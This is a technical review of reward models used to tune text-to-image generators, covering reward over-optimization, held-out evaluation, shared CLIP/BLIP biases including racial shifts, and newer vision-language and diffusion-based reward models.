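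*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better human evidence on OCR training. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO on an OCR reward raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve evaluators then compared images for 100 prompts and rated the tuned generator below the original on aesthetics and quality. Mao and colleagues didn't score these images with a held-out preference model, but the votes agree with the falls in score that *GARDO* measured in a very similar run.

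### Training on a preference model

Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to tune FLUX.1-dev on preference models. With HPS v2 as the training reward, its score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. Adding the CLIP score to HPS v2 made the problem milder but didn't remove it. With UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

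Wang and colleagues then scored the tuned generators with several preference models and three benchmarks of how well the images follow the prompt. In UniGenBench, their own benchmark, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks one to five points per prompt. In a separate test on 400 such points, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. Pref-GRPO is their proposed method.

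| Training reward | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPS v2 | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
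| Pref-GRPO | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

All four held-out preference scores rose after tuning on HPS v2, including ImageReward and UnifiedReward, whose backbones differ from that of HPS v2. Scores on all three benchmarks fell. On UniGenBench, the largest drop was in style, from 83.90 to 75.20, which fits the oversaturation that Wang and colleagues describe.

On T2I-CompBench, the color, shape and texture scores, which BLIP-VQA grades, all rose, with texture going from 62.66 to 66.13. The scores for spatial position and object counts, which depend on an object detector, all fell, with counting going from 61.88 to 56.34. Color also fell on GenEval, from 77.66 to 73.67. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so BLIP-VQA may not explain the disagreement on color, but a researcher who looked only at BLIP-based scores and preference models would have seen every score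 improve.

These held-out scores come from one version of each generator, so they don't show how the other rewards changed around step 160. If the scored version came from before the collapse, its images may really have looked better than the base model's, and the held-out rewards may have fallen later. Even then, the generator was already worse at putting the right number of objects in the right places, and none of the four preference scores reflected this.

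The UnifiedReward runs are more worrying for benchmark tests because the dark style appeared while PickScore, ImageReward, the aesthetic score and all three benchmarks rose. PickScore's gain of 0.46 implies that 61% of people would prefer the tuned images. Wang and colleagues judged the darkness by eye, and none of the scores in their table reflected it. Later work has studied this kind of failure directly.

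Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, asks a reward model to choose between every two images in a group and rewards each image with the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, small differences in score no longer matter. To separate the effect of comparing from the effect of a better reward model, Wang and colleagues also converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates and trained on those. This greatly reduced the dark style, but PickScore rose only from 22.88 to 22.91, a gap at which it predicts that 51% of people would prefer the new images, and ImageReward rose only from 1.38 to 1.39. Both held-out scores were higher for the better-looking generator, but by margins too small to reveal the problem.

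The optimizer matters as well as the reward. Tuning the same FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2 raised the GenEval score with DRaFT-LV but lowered it with GRPO. PickScore rose in both cases, so a higher PickScore didn't indicate whether the generator followed prompts better or worse.

### Equal scores and unequal votes

Mao and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82, which predicts that 75% of people would prefer the tuned images. But human evaluators rated those images below the base model's on quality, defined as freedom from artifacts and distortion. People might still have preferred the tuned images overall for other reasons, but the higher PickScore doesn't reveal the loss in quality.

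Mao and colleagues propose Adv-GRPO, which updates the reward model during training. They generate eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the tuned generator's images score higher on average than the reference images, they take it as a sign of reward hacking and fine-tune the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the reference images higher and the generator's images lower. The check requires no second reward model, but it assumes that Qwen-Image's images are better than the tuned generator's.

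Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, just below Flow-GRPO's 22.82. A gap that small implies an almost even split in preferences, but the evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images on quality 70% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives the same 70% as the result for aesthetics.) With 100 prompts, the standard error is under five percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the preference. Two generators with almost the same training reward can therefore differ greatly in quality. Mao and colleagues report no other preference model for these runs, so we don't know whether HPS v2 or ImageReward would have detected the difference.

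A third generator shows how misleading a score can be when one system trained on it and another did not. Mao and colleagues trained a small network on top of DINOv2, an image encoder, to distinguish the reference images from the generator's own, and used its output as the training reward. Training on this reward raised PickScore only from 21.70 to 21.90, which predicts that 55% of people would prefer the tuned generator's images to the base model's. The evaluators preferred them on aesthetics 72.4% of the time. The DINOv2-tuned generator also won 93.5% of comparisons on quality against the generator that Flow-GRPO had tuned on PickScore, although PickScore rates the Flow-GRPO generator 0.92 higher.

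### Does a different kind of training reward make the test stronger?

The runs trained on rules and the runs trained on preference models give different pictures of the held-out test.

| Training reward | Optimizer | Damage | Held-out preference scores | Tests of prompt content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | Plain GRPO | Noise, blurred backgrounds | All 5 fell | GenEval fell |
| GenEval | Plain GRPO | Noise, blurred backgrounds | 4 of 5 fell | OCR rose slightly |
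| OCR | FlowDPO | Visibly worse images | Both fell | GenEval fell |
| OCR | FlowDPO plus winners | Visibly worse images | Both rose slightly | GenEval rose slightly |
| HPS v2 | Flow-GRPO | Oversaturation | All 4 rose | All 3 fell |
| UnifiedReward | Flow-GRPO | Dark style | All 3 rose | All 3 rose |

When plain optimization of a rule-based reward damaged the images, scores from the held-out preference models nearly always fell, but when optimization of a preference model damaged them, scores from the other preference models rose. Shared errors can explain the difference. A program that reads text shares almost none of PickScore's mistakes about color or style, while preference models can share a bias toward vivid, detailed pictures.

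The two kinds of training reward also cause different damage. OCR tuning produces noise and blur, which people vote against, so preference models learned to score them low. HPS v2 tuning produces saturated color, which people often vote for in moderate amounts. The first kind of damage is easier for a held-out preference model to detect, even if the model's errors are no more independent. Han and colleagues argue that an OCR reward depends only on the text, so drift in the rest of the image is easy to notice. They argue that PickScore depends on the whole image, so a generator can drift while raising it and still produce images that look good enough for the drift to go unnoticed.

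The advantage isn't absolute. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward did not detect mild damage from an OCR reward when FlowDPO included training on winners, and PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 did not detect a large loss of diversity in the DiffusionNFT runs. A related preference model's score can also fall, as PickScore's did when the Pareto study tuned a generator on HPS v2 alone.

After generators were tuned on HPS v2, their scores fell on GenEval and the detector-based parts of T2I-CompBench, but not on any held-out preference model. The detector-based tests did not detect the dark style that came from tuning on UnifiedReward, because an object detector can find the right objects in a picture that is too dark. A check therefore seems to work best when it measures something the training reward doesn't, and no single check covers every kind of damage.

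None of these studies compares the two designs directly. Their generators, prompts, optimizers and training lengths all differ, so part of the contrast could come from how strongly each run optimized its reward. Mao and colleagues come closest, because they tuned one generator with the same algorithm on OCR and on PickScore and collected human votes on both runs, but they scored neither run with a held-out preference model. *GARDO* and Wang and colleagues report held-out scores but no human votes. Scoring Mao and colleagues' images with HPS v2, ImageReward and HPSv3 would show whether those scores agree with the votes in the OCR run and fail to reflect the loss of quality in the PickScore run.

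## Errors that CLIP and BLIP rewards make together

When researchers want a held-out reward with a different backbone from the CLIP-based PickScore and HPS v2, they usually choose ImageReward, which uses BLIP. This guards the evaluation only against errors specific to CLIP. Four studies have tested rewards from both families for particular errors.

### Detail that the prompt doesn't mention

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* tests how reward models score images made from longer prompts. Language models refined 800 short prompts from DiffusionDB and COCO Captions by adding details of style, light and texture, and six generators made images from both versions. The paper's argument is about rich images paired with short prompts, so presumably every image was scored against the short prompt. Each cell gives the average score for images made from the short prompts, then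 for images made from the refined ones.

| Generator | CLIPScore | BLIP matching score | ImageReward | HPS v2 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336, 0.309 | 0.697, 0.575 | 0.188, −0.078 | 0.267, 0.264 | 20.689, 20.395 | 5.884, 6.169 |
| SDXL | 0.367, 0.338 | 0.807, 0.715 | 0.719, 0.687 | 0.272, 0.271 | 21.853, 21.789 | 6.446, 6.857 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.340, 0.326 | 0.831, 0.757 | 0.955, 0.914 | 0.277, 0.276 | 22.034, 22.012 | 6.555, 6.780 |
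| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333, 0.326 | 0.818, 0.791 | 0.982, 0.967 | 0.279, 0.278 | 22.021, 21.899 | 6.642, 6.846 |

For all six generators, every score that uses the prompt falls and the aesthetic score rises, but the vote-trained rewards mostly fall only slightly. PickScore's average gap implies that 43% of people would choose the refined image for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that 47% to 49% would for each of the other five generators. ImageReward falls by 0.27 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by less than 0.09 on the rest.

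The lower scores are errors only if people prefer the refined images, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to compare the images. They infer the preference from the aesthetic score and from how they wrote the prompts. Experts checked 1,000 samples from a larger set of refined prompts and images and found that 97% of the prompts and 95% of the images met the researchers' requirements, mainly that they keep the original idea, but this doesn't show which image people would choose. The ImageReward dataset offers some indirect support for the preference, since its annotators gave higher ratings when prompts contained more phrases such as "highly detailed". Still, a person who types a short prompt may want a plain picture, and a lower score for an elaborate one would then be correct.

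The researchers blame the objective that CLIP and BLIP learn in pretraining, which rewards a match between image and text. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, I(v;t), and the remainder, I(v|t). They then approximate CLIP's similarity as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × [I(v;t) + I(v|t)])

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the image expresses all of them. If the image has 5 extra units of detail, the score is 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 extra units instead of 5, the score is 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50, though the image fits the text just as well. The researchers didn't measure these quantities, so the formula is closer to an analogy than a derivation, but it is consistent with CLIP and BLIP scoring refined images lower before any training on votes.

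Their remedy keeps CLIP's ViT-H/14 and changes the training labels. They refined 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, made an image from each with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and trained the ICT model to score these images 1, the maximum. For Pick-a-Pic's own images, the target is CLIP's similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1, so extra detail doesn't lower the target as long as the similarity stays above the threshold. The HP model takes only the image as input and learns to rank the refined image above the Pick-a-Pic winner, and the winner above the loser. Refined prompts raise HP scores for all six generators and ICT scores for five.

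On the researchers' test set, ICT and HP both rank the refined image above the Pick-a-Pic winner every time. The labels largely guarantee this result, but it shows that CLIP's architecture doesn't force a reward to score detail lower. The perfect score suggests that ICT and HP may recognize the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5, since the winners came from other generators. On pairs with real human votes, HP predicts the vote 65.0% of the time and PickScore 74.8%. PickScore ranks the refined image above the winner 75.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for plain CLIP, so learning from votes seems to have weakened CLIP's bias. ImageReward ranks the refined image higher 58.0% of the time, about the same as BLIP's matching score.

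Ten annotators compared images for 300 Parti-Prompts from versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo tuned on different rewards. They preferred the version tuned on ICT and HP together to the one tuned on PickScore 71.4% of the time. ImageReward, which was not used to tune either version, scored the PickScore version higher, at 1.106 against 1.011. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor also favored the PickScore version, while plain CLIP and BLIP's matching score favored the ICT and HP version, as the annotators did. The votes and scores appear to come from different prompts, and the researchers were testing their own rewards, ICT and HP. With those cautions, PickScore, a CLIP-based training reward, and ImageReward, a BLIP-based held-out reward, both rated the PickScore version too highly.

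### Pictures that are meant to look bad

Users sometimes want pictures that most people would find unattractive, such as blurred, badly lit or gloomy ones. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against tuning generators to a single general taste and test whether reward models recognize such pictures when the prompt asks for them. They had a language model rewrite 300 COCO captions so that each requested several qualities that annotators normally mark down. Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten, "anti-aesthetic" prompt.

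Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that takes images as input), then chose the image that better fit the anti-aesthetic prompt. Its choices agreed well with human ratings, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80. A reward model is correct if it scores the chosen image higher for the same prompt. A narrower test used images of happy people, edited so that only the expression changed, and a prompt that named the negative emotion.

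| Model | Backbone | Anti-aesthetic prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT-L | CLIP | 91.3% | | | |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1% | | | |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPS v2 (2.1 for the anti-aesthetic prompts) | CLIP | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

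Guessing would give 50%. Plain CLIP and BLIP usually pick the right image, so their encoders do capture whether a picture fits an unflattering prompt. Training on votes appears to introduce the error. ImageReward started from a BLIP network whose image encoder is the same size as plain BLIP's, yet it is 20 points less accurate than plain BLIP on the anti-aesthetic prompts. PickScore and HPS v2.1 started from the same CLIP weights, so the 29-point difference in their accuracy must come from later training. Starting from BLIP doesn't consistently prevent the error either, because ImageReward beats HPS v2.1 on the anti-aesthetic prompts but does worse than HPS v2 on all three emotions.

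The annotators' instructions may explain part of the difference. Pick-a-Pic's users had no set criteria, while ImageReward's annotators usually put fidelity above alignment. HPS v2's annotators also put image quality first, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). PickScore is much more accurate than the other two on the anti-aesthetic prompts, which fits this account. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and images, and Guo and colleagues can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the instructions.

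The bias toward attractive pictures also reflects human taste. Guo and colleagues accept that an average preference exists and say the reward models do what their developers intended, but they object to applying that average when a user has asked for something else. They argue that a generator can keep attractive pictures as its default, which a developer could defend because most users want them, and still follow an explicit request. They give Google's Nano Banana as an example.

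They also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and similar effects. The photographs came from AVA, a collection that also helped train the LAION aesthetic predictor. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. A generator then made a clean image from the content-only caption. Given the full caption, HPSv3 scored the clean image an average of 5.90 points higher than the photograph, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitate worn film and about 8 for intentional blur and for extreme exposure.

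HPSv3's training data included real photographs as well as generated images, so unfamiliarity with photographs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But each comparison is between a real photograph and a generated image, and the test has no matching set of ordinary, clean photographs, so some of the 5.90 points could reflect a preference for the look of generated images. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would place them tenth of twelve on its August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Guo and colleagues ran these tests only on HPSv3, so the results show that the bias extends beyond CLIP and BLIP rewards but not how large it is in PickScore or ImageReward.

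Tuning a generator on these rewards can give it the same bias. DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its image for the anti-aesthetic prompt fit that prompt no better than its image for the plain caption. HPSv3, which was not used in the tuning, gave DanceFlux's images for the anti-aesthetic prompts an average score of 12.78, compared with 9.07 for FLUX.1-dev's. Guo and colleagues computed these averages against the plain captions, which leave out the requested style. A researcher who tested only on ordinary prompts would see the higher score and miss DanceFlux's lost ability to follow anti-aesthetic prompts.

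The effect differs between rewards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore also scored higher on HPSv3, 10.68 against 6.54, but Guo and colleagues found no significant drop in how often it followed the anti-aesthetic prompts.

### The race of the people in the picture

A prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" doesn't specify the doctor's race or sex, so improving the picture shouldn't change either. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether it does with ReNO, optimizing one reward at a time. For 15 occupations, they searched for starting noise that made a generator produce, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then ran ReNO for 100 rounds from that noise.

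The apparent race and sex of the person in each image were classified before and after optimization by comparing the image's CLIP ViT-L/14 vector with average vectors for photographs of people who had reported their own race and sex. The results cover 1,800 images from three one-step generators. The last row shows a baseline reward that measures only fine-grained frequency patterns in the image and was not trained on any data.

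| Reward optimized | Backbone | Black to White | Asian to White | Latino to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 8.3% |
| Frequency baseline | None | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |

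Optimizing HPS v2 or ImageReward turned more than 80% of the images of Black subjects into images that the classifier labeled White. Of the images that started as White, 99.1% stayed White with HPS v2 and 96.7% with ImageReward. Minimizing HPS v2 changed 16.2% of the White subjects to Black, compared with 0.2% when maximizing it. The figures for Latino subjects are the least certain, because only 78 images started in that group.

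HPS v2 and ImageReward have the strongest effect, although their backbones differ. PickScore started from the same weights as HPS v2 but is close to the baseline for Black subjects. The encoder therefore can't be the main cause. HPS v2 and ImageReward both learned from hired annotators and from DiffusionDB prompts, and PickScore learned from neither. This suggests that the votes or the prompts are responsible, but the experiment can't show which. The votes are a plausible source because Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found racial and gender preferences in the HPS and PickScore datasets. Plain CLIP also shifts more Black subjects to White than the baseline does, which suggests that pretraining also contributes.

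The researchers kept ReNO's default weights, which differ from reward to reward, so PickScore's small effect on race could partly reflect a low weight. But PickScore changed the images in other ways. In a separate test with prompts that named the person's sex, it raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any reward. ImageReward's annotators had to rate harmlessness and Pick-a-Pic's users did not, which may partly explain the difference.

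The classifier is another weak point because it is itself a CLIP model and could label a change in lighting or style as a change in race. The researchers tried measuring skin tone instead, but it was too sensitive to lighting. Their second experiment avoids the problem by scoring existing sets of matched images that differ mainly in the person's race and sex. HPS v2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, so the bias is present in the scores before any optimization.

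The best evidence from the original ReNO test was that ImageReward rose when it was left out of the objective. These results weaken that evidence, because HPS v2.1 was still being optimized. For prompts that show people, optimization could have raised ImageReward by making the subjects whiter. The size of this effect is unknown, because Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't report how ImageReward changed when they optimized HPS v2. Holding out PickScore would be a better test for this error, even though it has the same CLIP backbone as HPS v2.1.

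### Duplicated limbs and fused objects

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps. They tried four training rewards: HPS v2; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt; and HPS v2 combined with the detector. Training on HPS v2 oversaturated the colors, and training on the detector or ORM led to simple scenes centered on one object. Under all four rewards, the samples included duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head. PickScore didn't rise consistently in any of the runs.

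None of these runs used a BLIP reward, but the researchers also tested a wider set of scores on 202 pairs of images. Human judges found visible structural faults in one image of each pair and none in the other. Ties count as half correct.

| Score | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
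| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPS v2 does no better than guessing. ImageReward does better, perhaps because its annotators rated whether images were free of errors, but it still scores the faulty image higher in 62 pairs. If its mistakes were unrelated to those of HPS v2, both would be wrong on about 29 pairs. A larger overlap would be direct evidence of shared error, but Hong and colleagues report only a total for each score, not how many pairs both get wrong.

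ArtifactReward is a proposed additional training reward. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.75. Qwen2.5-VL was not retrained. Instead, a language model repeatedly rewrote an initial one-line question after analyzing the mistakes it led to on about 200 labeled images, and the versions that worked best were kept. The paper doesn't report whether those images overlap with the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 on those pairs may be too high.

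The next table shows scores for the smaller, one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o graded realism and aesthetics. EvalAlign, a benchmark that also relies on a multimodal language model, measured faithfulness, or how plausible the objects and bodies are. Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
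| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.764 |
| HPS v2 | 0.452, 0.576 | 0.612, 0.547 | 0.757, 0.930 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410, 0.555 | 0.440, 0.507 | 0.783, 0.895 |
| ORM | 0.475, 0.560 | 0.506, 0.510 | 0.756, 0.914 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481, 0.577 | 0.596, 0.521 | 0.784, 0.876 |

Without ArtifactReward, faithfulness stayed within 0.02 of the base model's score in every run, so by this measure the base model already had the faults and the four rewards did not remove them. Adding ArtifactReward raised faithfulness and realism in every run but lowered the aesthetic grade in both runs that used HPS v2, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated color. On the larger, seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training with HPS v2 alone raised the aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653 and lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. A held-out score that mainly measured looks would have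 missed the loss of realism.

The study can't show whether the blind spot comes from the encoder or the votes, because the rewards that failed include a CLIP model, an object detector and a multimodal language model. None of them was trained specifically to find malformed objects. UnifiedReward, which also uses a vision-language model, gave the same score to both images in 92 of the 202 pairs, while Qwen2.5-VL separated nearly all of them when prompted directly about artifacts. The wording of the prompt may therefore matter as much as the backbone. The study reports no human votes on the tuned generators, and the judges that found the improvement are language models of the same general type as ArtifactReward, so they may share some of its errors.

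## Judges with a different backbone

The errors that CLIP and BLIP rewards share seem to come partly from the votes they were trained on, but developers have put much of their effort into replacing the encoder. Since 2025 they have built reward models on vision-language models and on image generators. These could be more independent held-out rewards than the older models, but several learned from the same votes as PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward.

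### What the newer models are built on

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Three of the five authors had also worked on HPS v2. HPSv3 gives each image a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number, and training averages the predicted preference over both distributions:

P(image 1 wins) = average of sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ ~ N(μ₁, σ₁) and r₂ ~ N(μ₂, σ₂)

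If the means differ by 2 and both σ are zero, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose the better image. If both σ are 2, the prediction drops to about 73%. A vote for the other image then adds less to the training loss, so one careless annotator has less effect on training. UnifiedReward, which several reinforcement learning studies used as a held-out score, also has a vision-language backbone, LLaVA-OV-7B.

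*HPSv3++* (June 2026) moves HPSv3 to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and fine-tunes it on votes on images from Qwen-Image, a much stronger generator than most of those behind the older datasets. The scoring network also takes two extra inputs: the generator's ability, which it infers from the images, and the stage of reinforcement learning, which the user supplies as a number from 0 to 1. For the same Qwen-Image images, raising that number from 0 to 1 widened the average spread of scores within a group from 0.99 to 1.21. Anyone using HPSv3++ as a held-out reward therefore has to keep that number fixed.

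Other developers turn the generator into a reward model. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a diffusion transformer that processes image and text together in one network. It compresses the image as the generator would and mixes in 0.5% noise, because the network has only learned to handle noisy inputs. It then averages the image features at four of the network's 38 layers, and a small added network turns the result into a score.

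DiNa-LRM, from Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), works in a similar way. They built it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it at every noise level, treating each vote as less certain the noisier the images are. An earlier model, LRM, from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL to score unfinished images partway through denoising. All three can score a generator's compressed images without decoding them into pixels. For DiNa-LRM, this cut the peak memory of a ReFL step by 51% compared with HPSv3.

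The table gives each model's accuracy in predicting human votes on four test sets. A dash marks a figure missing from the papers' comparison tables.

| Reward model | Backbone | Training votes | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 652,000 pairs from HPDv3, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, 150,000 from Midjourney, 120,000 from ImageReward | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
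| DiT-Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Same mixture as HPSv3 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL-8B | Starts from a version of HPSv3; adds 191,466 pairs from HPDv3++ | 66.0% | 70.5% | – | 86.7% |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OV-7B | – | 63.8% | 62.5% | 83.1% | 72.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | About 800,000 pairs from HPDv3 | 60.3% | – | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| LRM | SDXL | 168,539 filtered pairs from Pick-a-Pic, plus some ties | 60.4% | – | 71.2% | 53.8% |

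### Old votes in the new mixtures

HPSv3 was trained on 1.52 million pairs. Of these, 43% came from HPDv3, a dataset that Ma and colleagues collected for the purpose, and 10% from choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The other 47% came from Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and ImageReward's data. So when a developer tunes a generator on HPSv3 or DiT-Reward, none of PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward is fully held out, although the encoders differ. HPSv3++ starts from a version of HPSv3, so it presumably reflects the same votes.

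The new HPDv3 votes add information. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with very high agreement for training. HPSv3 predicts 76.9% of HPDv3's test votes, compared with about 65% for PickScore and HPS v2. But some older influences remain. Many of the new images came from HPD v2's prompts, and the instructions warned annotators not to consider only how well the picture matched the text. Ma and colleagues also used an aesthetic model to choose the dataset's high-quality photographs. It was a retrained version of LAION's design, because they found that LAION's own model favored oil paintings. This selection may partly explain why HPSv3 gives low scores to deliberately unattractive pictures.

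DiNa-LRM appears more independent of PickScore. HPDv3 includes pairs from HPD v2 but apparently none from Pick-a-Pic, and the backbones are unrelated apart from the CLIP text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM for 150 steps and tracked PickScore, which they call the "golden" score. PickScore rose along with the training reward, and faster than when they tuned on HPSv3. They report no human votes on the tuned images. They also found that longer runs can add unrequested objects or cause the style to drift.

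A reward model with a new backbone can also pick up an older reward's preferences from the way its training votes are filtered. LRM's developers wanted pairs in which the winner was better in several respects, so they kept a Pick-a-Pic pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on CLIPScore and VQAScore (another measure of fit to the prompt) and at most 0.5 lower on the aesthetic predictor. About a third of the pairs passed. They also tried a stricter filter that required the winner's aesthetic score to be at least as high as the loser's, and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each version of LRM. The tuned generator's aesthetic score was 5.77 with no filter, 5.95 with the chosen filter and 6.39 with the strict one. LRM contains no CLIP image encoder, but it learned to reward what a CLIP-based score had selected. The paper then evaluates its tuned generators with several scores,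 including the aesthetic predictor and PickScore, which was also trained on Pick-a-Pic.

*HPSv3++* reports a filter with a similar effect. Qwen3-VL-32B and HPSv3 judged the same pair as each new human voter, and the developers discarded the vote if both models disagreed with it. Together with the removal of bad prompts, this reduced the data from about 309,000 pairs to 212,000. Some of the discarded votes were surely mistakes, but the filter also removes votes that could have corrected an error HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL share. The test pairs seem to have passed the same filter, so HPSv3++'s accuracy on them (79.1% for aesthetics and 88.1% for following the prompt) is probably too high.

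### One set of votes, several encoders

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on each older dataset separately, and CLIP on the full HPSv3 mixture. Together with the older rewards and DiT-Reward, these models cover four sets of votes, each used to train at least two encoders. The table omits the Pick-a-Pic test set because the papers appear to score it differently.

| Training votes | Backbone | ImageReward | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
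|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | CLIP (PickScore) | 61.6% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic | Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.0% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP (ImageReward) | 65.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| ImageReward | Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.5% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| HPD v2 | CLIP (HPS v2) | 65.7% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPD v2 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.6% | 82.3% | 66.6% |
| HPSv3 mixture | CLIP | 62.4% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| HPSv3 mixture | Qwen2-VL-7B (HPSv3) | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
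| HPSv3 mixture | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (DiT-Reward) | 67.0% | 85.6% | 77.6% |

With Pick-a-Pic's votes, replacing CLIP with a far larger vision-language model changed accuracy by less than a point on every test set. The two models may still make different mistakes, but the votes seem to have determined how well each predicts other people's choices. The backbone mattered more with ImageReward's votes, where Qwen2-VL scored 6.5 points higher than BLIP on HPD v2 and 4.8 points higher on HPDv3. The largest gain, from about 65% to 77% on HPDv3, needed both the new votes and a large backbone, since CLIP trained on the full mixture reached only 63.5%.

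Comparing HPSv3 with DiT-Reward comes closest to a controlled test of encoders, and the two are almost equally accurate on all three sets. But their accuracies don't show how often they make the same mistakes. On HPDv3's test pairs, HPSv3 is wrong 23.1% of the time and DiT-Reward 22.4%. Both would be wrong on about 5% of pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and on 22.4% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. With these accuracies, the two rewards could agree on anywhere from 55% to 99% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues don't report how often both are wrong on the same pair. This would be simple to compute from the two sets of scores, and HPDv3 is well suited to it because many people judged each pair. On noisier test sets, two rewards may both be marked wrong only because the recorded vote was a fluke.

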